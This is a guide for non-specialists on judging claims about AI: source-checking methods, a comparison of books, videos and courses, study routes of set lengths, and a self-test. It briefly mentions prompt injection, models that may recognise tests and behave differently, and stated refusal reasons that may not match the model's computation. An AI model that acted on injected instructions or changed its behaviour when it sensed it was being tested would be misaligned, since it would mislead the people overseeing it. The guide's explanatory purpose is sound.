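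Schools can teach lateral reading. *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024) cites a field study of government classes across a school district, in which 271 pupils had six lessons on lateral reading and 228 had their usual lessons. The pupils who were taught lateral reading became significantly better at judging whether online material was credible. However, *Althea* (2026) notes that the effects of such teaching fade unless people keep practising. The studies also concerned ordinary websites, so they are only indirect evidence about technical claims.

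Lateral reading on a claim about AI often takes a few minutes. A manager who sees a ranking of AI systems can look up the company that published it and find out what it sells. A reporter who reads that "researchers found" something can look for the original paper, and then for what other researchers wrote about it. For Apple's 2025 puzzle paper, that search would have shown that some of the river-crossing puzzles in its tests were impossible to solve.

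### The competent outsider

Lateral reading fits an idea from science education. Noah Feinstein argued in 2011 that schools try to turn everyone into a junior scientist but mostly produce "marginal insiders", who have been taught many facts and theories without learning how to use them. He wanted schools to produce "competent outsiders", who can recognise when science bears on a problem of theirs and get what they need from people who know it. That takes much less than interactional expertise, because a competent outsider has to find and question specialists but doesn't have to talk like them.

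In 2022, Jonathan Osborne and Daniel Pimentel applied the idea to misinformation. They suggested asking whether a source has a conflict of interest, whether it has the relevant expertise, and whether the relevant experts agree. These questions are similar to Goldman's kinds of evidence.

The evidence for this approach is thinner than for lateral reading. Much of it comes from case studies of how people use science. In a British study from 1993, for example, parents of children with Down's syndrome had little use for doctors' explanations of chromosomes and wanted to know how to feed and care for their children. This shows that school science can miss what people need, but not that lessons in being a competent outsider would lead to better decisions, or that people could do without the science altogether. A parent who doesn't know what a chromosome is may struggle to question a specialist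 about a new treatment.

### When all the sources are wrong

Checking sources can fail badly if the sources all share the same mistake. In early 2025, a careful reader who looked up when AI would solve a famous mathematical problem would have found a large survey of published researchers with no obvious conflict of interest. Their median answer was about 2054. More checking would mostly have turned up more people who thought it was far away.

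Goldman's test partly answers this, because it applies to a consensus too. The researchers in that survey were guessing from much the same papers and the same experience of slower progress, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than 1,000 independent observations would have been. A reader who asked how they knew would have had good reason to treat 2054 as very uncertain, but no reason to replace it with 2026.

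Non-specialists who ignore the experts don't usually do better. The public's forecasts were worse than the specialists' in the 2022 tournament and slower to change in 2026. Someone who reasons alone can also make the same mistake as the experts, since they learned about the subject from the same sources. It helps to look at evidence that doesn't depend on the experts' opinions, such as test results over time. Anyone who had plotted the scores on hard mathematics tests during 2025 would have seen them rising quickly, regardless of the survey results.

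### What to work out and what to leave to others

A workable rule is for non-specialists to judge what a claim means and whether the evidence, if accurate, would support it, and to rely on specialists to judge whether the evidence is accurate. Non-specialists can do their part with a conceptual background, some arithmetic and the procedure for checking benchmarks, but verifying the evidence usually takes access to the model or years of practice.

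| Question | Who should answer it |
|---|---|
| Does a score on these tasks justify the headline? | The reader |
| Is the difference between two scores larger than chance would explain? | The reader, or anyone who knows basic statistics |
| Do these five sources rest on one piece of evidence? | The reader |
| Did the training data include the test questions? | Someone who can search the data |
| Does this pattern of activations mean that the model expected a test? | Interpretability researchers, preferably from more than one organisation |
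| Will AI be able to do this job in five years? | Nobody reliably, so use the range of a panel's forecasts |

Non-specialists can reject an expert's conclusion when it goes beyond what the expert measured. A clash with their own idea of how a model works isn't a good reason to reject the measurement itself. People make this mistake when they say that a next-word predictor can't have proved a theorem.

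When specialists disagree about whether the evidence is accurate, a non-specialist who has to act can compare the harm each possible mistake would do. Suppose two evaluators disagree about whether a hospital's new AI system misses certain tumours. The hospital's manager can ask radiologists to keep reading every scan until someone has repeated the test, without first deciding which evaluator is right.

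## Which books and courses serve this purpose, and in what order?

Most introductions to deep learning are meant to train practitioners, so a non-specialist has to use them selectively. None covers everything needed to judge claims about AI. But one free video explains most of how developers make a chatbot, and ten hours is enough to watch it and practise judging some real claims.

### What to look for

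Seven questions help in choosing a book or course:

- What does the reader have to know already?
- How many hours does it take?
- Does it explain how developers train current models, including the stages after pretraining?
- Can someone follow it without doing the exercises?
- Does the author separate what researchers have found from what the author expects or fears?
- When did the author last revise it?
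- What does it cost?

A book's publication date matters more for some subjects than others. A reader can still learn gradient descent from a 2016 book, but not why today's chatbots refuse some requests.

### Videos and books with few formulas

The best place to start is *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, an early 2025 video for a general audience by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. The Decoder's *Want to understand ChatGPT?*, a trade-press article, called it possibly the clearest explanation yet of how language models work. The video lasts three and a half hours and, according to an index by the blogger olxyk, covers every main stage of building a model, from collecting web text to reinforcement learning. It predates the agents that now work for hours at a time, and it doesn't teach viewers how to check a press release.

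Karpathy also recorded a one-hour talk in 2023, which he later described as "just a re-recording of a random talk". Willison (2023) recommends it and points out a section on security that starts about 45 minutes in. That section covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text that the model will read, so it is still useful to an official whose department wants to connect a chatbot to its email.

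Grant Sanderson's YouTube channel, 3Blue1Brown, has the best pictures of what happens inside a neural network. Four videos from 2017 follow a network that recognises handwritten digits, and several from 2024 explain transformers, for a total of about two and a half hours. They show gradient descent and attention in more detail than Karpathy does, but barely cover post-training. The videos are so pleasant to watch that viewers can easily overestimate how much they have understood, so it helps to pause and predict the next step.

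Andrew Glassner's *Deep Learning: A Visual Approach* (2021) is the book for someone who wants the whole subject explained in words and drawings. It has hardly any formulas and includes a chapter on transformers, but it came out before ChatGPT and is more than 700 pages long.

Anil Ananthaswamy's *Why Machines Learn* (2024) is a history of the mathematics behind machine learning. It has more equations than most popular books and suits a curious reader better than one with little time. Its last full chapter explains well why huge networks don't simply overfit. The main chapters stop before generative models, so a reader could finish the book without learning what fine-tuning is.

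### Textbooks

Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023) is the best textbook for a non-specialist who can put up with some formulas. Prince told RBC Borealis, a Canadian bank's AI laboratory where he used to work, that he had economists, biologists and climate scientists in mind as well as engineers. The book has no proofs and almost no code. The main text makes sense without the problems at the end of each chapter, though Prince recommends doing them.

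Even the book's easier chapters assume the mathematics of a second-year undergraduate in a quantitative subject. The mathematics educator Justin Skycak praises the book highly in *The Best Neural Nets Textbook That I've Seen So Far*, but places it third in a four-stage programme, after university mathematics and older kinds of machine learning. A reader with only school algebra will get stuck if they start at page 1 and try to follow every line, but they can still learn a lot from about 100 of the 540 pages if they take the formulas on trust.

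Prince's section on language models uses GPT-3, from 2020, as its example, and stops before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. His introduction also asserts that a text generator "only knows about the statistics of language" and doesn't understand its answers, as if this followed from how it works. This is a mistake, and the experiments with Othello and rhyme suggest that such models learn more than that. Elsewhere he is careful, and he gives a chapter to what researchers can't yet explain. The PDF is free, while Penguin Random House lists the printed book at $90. Prince has said that he plans a second edition, so it makes sense to look for one before paying.

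Christopher and Hugh Bishop's *Deep Learning* (2024) concentrates on ideas they expect to last. The publisher recommends it to newcomers, but it suits only those who are comfortable with probability and calculus. It has no chapter on reinforcement learning. Prince's book is enough for a non-specialist. Batra, who teaches a course on deep learning, assigns it as the main text and offers the Bishops' book for extra rigour.

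Batra lists *Deep Learning* (2016) by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville as a "classic". It is still sound on the mathematics of training, but it was published a year before the transformer, so it does not cover today's language models. Non-specialists no longer have a good reason to begin with it, though many old reading lists still recommend it.

Michael Nielsen's free online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (2015) has aged in the same way. Its code is in Python 2.7, which Python's developers stopped supporting in 2020, and readers need some programming experience, according to the introduction, *What this book is about*. The fourth chapter is still worth an hour because its interactive pictures show why a network can approximate almost any function.

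Fleuret's *The Little Book of Deep Learning* (2023) covers the subject in 179 phone-sized pages. François Fleuret, a computer scientist at the University of Geneva, wrote it for people with a background in science or engineering. The best version to get is the free one from May 2024. An engineer who has become a judge or a civil servant could read it in a few evenings, but readers without a technical background will probably find it too compressed.

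Several older introductions have new editions that add language models. Serrano's *Grokking Machine Learning, 2nd Edition* (2026) looks the most promising for non-specialists because it explains each idea with pictures and examples before any formal notation. Manning's *Grokking AI Algorithms, Second Edition* and No Starch Press' *Practical Deep Learning, second edition* both rely on working code, so they better suit readers who want to build things. MIT's *Fundamentals of Large Language Models*, a self-paced online course, covers how models work but also teaches prompt writing, which is more useful for using models than for judging claims about them.

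### Introductions to AI safety

Many introductions to AI safety also try to persuade or recruit the reader, so it matters more here that the author separates findings from forecasts.

Richard Ngo's "A short introduction to machine learning" (2021) takes about fifteen minutes to read and uses no mathematics. It is a useful overview of how machine learning, deep learning and reinforcement learning fit together, but Karpathy's video makes most of it unnecessary. Ajeya Cotra's 2021 supplement takes about an hour and is still one of the clearest accounts of how the choice of training signal affects what a model learns. Cotra wrote it to support an essay on why alignment could be hard, so its examples probably favor that view. The supplement also predates reasoning models.

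Dan Hendrycks's textbook is free online and as an audiobook. It is unusually broad, with chapters on engineering disasters, complex systems and cooperation between countries as well as on AI. In the open-access edition, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, calls it "the most comprehensive exposition for the case that AI raises catastrophic risks". As that description suggests, the book argues for one position rather than surveying the evidence on both sides. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on these risks. The book came out in 2024, before most of the experiments and incidents that people now argue about.

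*AI Safety Atlas*, by Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024), goes deeper into the technical side. In their funding application on Manifund, a site for charitable grants, they point out that Hendrycks fits evaluations, monitoring and interpretability into one subsection, whereas the Atlas has whole chapters on evaluations and interpretability. They also list moving public opinion on AI risk there as one of the project's aims. Readers rated the newer chapters 4.2 out of 5 on average and the older ones 3.7, though such ratings don't measure learning.

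Grey and Segerie's *Chapter 05*, on evaluations, is the most useful Atlas chapter for judging claims. It takes a little over two hours and unintentionally provides a good exercise, which is to work out which of two conflicting statements is right. Grey and Segerie write that tests for dangerous capabilities "establish upper bounds on what models can do". They later write that tests can confirm that a model has a capability but can't prove that it lacks one. The second statement is right, because a test shows the least a model can do.

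BlueDot Impact, a non-profit, runs free online courses. Two of the shortest, The Future of AI and AI Foundations, take two hours each. The Future of AI has no prerequisites. BlueDot Impact describes AI Foundations as suitable for people who need to judge safety techniques but have only high-school mathematics. Its exercises are optional. One of its key takeaways is that a neural network "has its reward function optimised through gradient descent", which could confuse a beginner because training changes the network's parameters, not the reward.

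The longer courses offer conversation with a specialist, which books can't. In BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, participants spend 15 hours reading and writing and 10 hours in discussion with about eight others, led by someone who works on AI safety. The course is up to date, since its list of units now includes the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. But it describes itself as a "launchpad for your AI safety career" and addresses people who already doubt that AI companies have a serious plan, though one unit examines objections to the course's arguments. A sceptical legislator could learn a lot from it, provided they also read some critics who aren't on the reading list.

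BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course takes 30 hours and covers interpretability, evaluations and scalable oversight. It is for people who might do the research, but it is nearly as useful to grant-makers who fund it. BlueDot considers *AI Foundations* enough preparation.

### Critical reading

Melanie Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) teaches readers to ask what a test measured. For example, computers supposedly learned to read better than people on a set of questions called SQuAD. As Prince's textbook also explains, the computer only had to mark which words in a given passage answered the question. That is useful, but much less than most people mean by reading. Mitchell's method is safer to copy than her conclusions, because the book is older than GPT-3 and its lists of things that AI can't do are badly out of date.

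*AI Snake Oil* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is strongest on software that is supposed to predict what people will do, such as whether they will commit another crime or leave a job. Chapters 2 and 3, which explain why these predictions so often fail, have aged well because the main obstacle is missing information about people's lives, which better language models don't supply. The chapters on generative AI and existential risk need more caution because they predate reasoning models and AI's 2026 results in mathematics.

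### The works compared

The hours are rough estimates for a careful reader, except for the videos and BlueDot's courses.

| Work and date | Needed beforehand | Hours | Covers post-training? | Works without exercises? | Separates findings from forecasts? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, 2025 | Nothing | 3.5 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Free |
| 3Blue1Brown, 2017 and 2024 | School algebra | 2.5 | Barely | Yes | Yes | Free |
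| Glassner, 2021 | School algebra | 40 | No | Yes | Yes | Paid |
| Ananthaswamy, 2024 | Some calculus helps | 15 | No | Yes | Yes | Paid |
| Prince, 2023 | University mathematics | 60, or 12 for a selection | No | Yes | Mostly | Free PDF |
| Bishop and Bishop, 2024 | University mathematics | 80 | Briefly | With effort | Yes | Free online |
| Goodfellow and others, 2016 | University mathematics | 80 | No | With effort | Yes | Free online |
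| Nielsen, 2015 | Some programming and calculus | 30 | No | Partly | Yes | Free |
| Fleuret, 2023, revised 2024 | A science background | 8 | Briefly | Yes | Yes | Free PDF |
| Ngo, 2021 | Nothing | 0.25 | No | Yes | Mostly | Free |
| Cotra, 2021 | Nothing | 1 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Free |
| Hendrycks, 2024 | Nothing for most chapters | 30 | Briefly | Yes | Partly | Free online |
| AI Safety Atlas, 2024 to 2025 | The basics of training | 20 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Free |
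| BlueDot Impact, AI Foundations | School mathematics | 2 | In outline | Yes | Mostly | Free |
| BlueDot Impact, AGI Strategy, 2026 | Nothing | 25 | In outline | No, discussion is central | Partly | Free |
| Mitchell, 2019 | Nothing | 10 | No | Yes | Yes | Paid |
| *AI Snake Oil*, 2024 | Nothing | 10 | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Paid |

Three of the long books are worth reading in part.

| Book | Read | Skip |
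|---|---|---|
| Prince | Chapters 1, 2, 8, 20 and 21; sections 3.1 to 3.2, 6.1 to 6.2, 12.1 to 12.2, 12.5 and 12.7 | Chapters 5, 7, 9 to 11 and 13 to 19 |
| Glassner | The chapters on measuring performance, training and testing, overfitting, neural networks, backpropagation, transformers and reinforcement learning | Information theory, data preparation, the older classifiers, autoencoders and creative applications |
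| Hendrycks | AI Fundamentals, Single-Agent Safety and Governance | Complex Systems and most of the machine ethics |

Chapter 8 of Prince is the most valuable for judging claims, because it explains how to measure a model's performance on new cases. Chapter 20 is difficult, but a reader can skip the technical details and still learn which questions are open.

### Ten hours

This route suits a voter, a judge with one AI case or a reporter who only occasionally covers AI.

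1. Watch 3Blue1Brown's first two videos on neural networks (40 minutes).
2. With a pencil, train the one-parameter model with a step size of 0.15, writing down each prediction first (20 minutes).
3. Watch Karpathy's long video, preferably over two or three days (3.5 hours).
4. Explain aloud how a chatbot gets from a question to an answer, then go back to whatever part was vague (30 minutes).
5. Read chapter 2 of *AI Snake Oil* (1.5 hours).
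6. Take two recent claims from the news and put the seven questions about benchmarks to each (3 hours).
7. Do the self-test below (30 minutes).

Someone who finishes these books and courses can tell a model from a product and training from inference, and can usually say what a headline leaves out. They will still need help judging claims about what goes on inside a model.

### Forty hours

This adds 30 hours to the first route. It suits a reporter who covers AI regularly, or someone who advises a legislator.

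1. Watch the rest of 3Blue1Brown's series (2 hours).
2. Read the selection from Prince, or from Glassner if the formulas are too much (12 hours).
3. Have a coding agent repeat the experiment with random labels, and predict the four scores first (1 hour).
4. Read the Atlas chapter on evaluations (2.5 hours).
5. Read Hendrycks on single-agent safety (3.5 hours).
6. Read one developer's safety report on a new model next to an outside evaluator's findings about the same model (3 hours).
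7. Re-analyse three more claims, at least one of them about safety (6 hours).

The sixth step matters because textbooks don't show what companies leave out. By the end, the reader can follow most safety reports and predict roughly what would happen if a developer changed the training data, the reward or the scaffold. They can also tell when a question needs a specialist, and what kind.

### A hundred and fifty hours

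Few people need this much. It adds 110 hours to the second route and is for full-time AI reporters, technical advisers to governments, and grant-makers who choose between technical proposals.

1. Take AGI Strategy (25 hours).
2. Work through Prince's chapters 2 to 9, 12 and 19, with the appendices on mathematics and a few of the notebooks (35 hours).
3. Take Technical AI Safety (30 hours).
4. With a coding agent's help, reproduce one small published result, including the comparison that the researchers used (12 hours).
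5. Spend eight hours talking with practitioners who disagree with one another, and ask each which recent papers they ignore and why.

Endemann recommends knowing PyTorch, a programming library for deep learning, before starting Prince's notebooks. A coding agent can now explain the code line by line, so a reader can postpone learning PyTorch. Anyone who can't get a place on a BlueDot course could read the rest of the Atlas and arrange their own discussions, though this takes more discipline.

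After 150 hours of study, someone can read the methods section of an interpretability paper and say what the results would look like if the method had failed. They still can't confirm that a company's data are accurate, and they may be more likely than before to think they can.

### A self-test

Readers can cover the right-hand column and answer the questions in writing. No study has tested whether the questions predict good judgement, so they are only a way of finding gaps in knowledge.

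| Question | What a good answer includes |
|---|---|
| 1. A model's score on a benchmark rises from 60% to 72% in two months, but its developer hasn't retrained it. How? | A better scaffold, more computing per question, more attempts, or a change in the questions or the marking |
| 2. A chatbot correctly describes an event from after its training data ended. What could explain it? | A search tool, text that someone put in the context window, or a lucky guess |
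| 3. A system gives the right answer for 97% of patients, of whom 3% have the disease. Is it any good? | It may be useless, because a system that always answers "healthy" would do as well |
| 4. One model gets 50 of 100 questions right. Another gets 56 right on a different but equally hard set. Which is better? | Nobody can tell, since ruling out luck would take a gap of about 14 points |
| 5. A vendor says its model has 70 billion parameters and runs entirely on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. What is odd? | At two bytes each, the parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and strong compression to half a byte still leaves 35, so the model is probably smaller or running on a server |
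| 6. A start-up built "its own AI" for $50,000. What should a funder ask? | Whose model it started from, whose outputs it trained on, and whether the figure includes failed attempts |
| 7. A model misbehaved in none of 50 test runs. How often might it misbehave? | Perhaps 6% of the time, which would still give a clean record about once in 22 tries, or more often if it recognised the test |
| 8. A model writes that it refused a request because the request was dangerous. Is that why it refused? | Perhaps, but the written reason may not match the computation, so someone has to change the request and see what happens |
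| 9. An expert says that AI can't plan a clinical trial because it only predicts words. What should a legislator ask? | What happened when people tried it, with which tools, and who judged the plans |

Anyone who misses questions 3, 4 or 7 needs practice with percentages more than another book on AI. Mistakes on 1, 2 or 5 are a reason to go back to Karpathy. Willison's notes on the earlier talk include the calculation for question 5, because Karpathy's example is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Readers who have trouble with 8 may benefit from reading more about safety.

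### Staying current

Facts about AI expire at very different speeds, so it helps to know which ones to look up again.

| How long it lasts | Examples |
|---|---|
| Decades | Gradient descent, overfitting, the arithmetic of small samples, conflicts of interest |
| A few years | The usual stages of training, the transformer, common ways of testing for misconduct |
| Months | Which model leads, record scores, prices, how far open models are behind |

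The Atlas has a good example of the last kind. To show how quickly tests become obsolete, Grey and Segerie write in the evaluations chapter, last updated in January 2025, that researchers expected the FrontierMath benchmark to "resist AIs for several years", but OpenAI's o3 scored 25.2% within months. Their point still holds, but the example is out of date because the best score is now 94%.

Numbers in textbooks also go out of date. The GPT-3 in Prince's book could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, and some models now accept a million. The idea of a context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is as useful as ever. Readers who write the date next to every number in their notes will find it easier to tell which ones may be outdated.

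Almost no one can keep up with the research itself. Prince told RBC Borealis around the end of 2023 that more than 4,000 machine learning papers came out every month, and that many online articles only add confusion. An hour or two a month is enough for most non-specialists if they spend it on a few sources with different interests. They could look at the latest results from an independent tester such as Epoch AI, read the summary of one new safety report, and read one critic of whatever is getting the most attention. The *International AI Safety Report* is a good yearly check, though its evidence is always some months old.

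It also helps to write down five predictions about AI once or twice a year, with a probability for each, such as a 30% chance that a certain benchmark score passes 80% by June. Checking them later takes a few minutes and can show someone that their expectations are repeatedly wrong in the same direction, which books and courses would not reveal.
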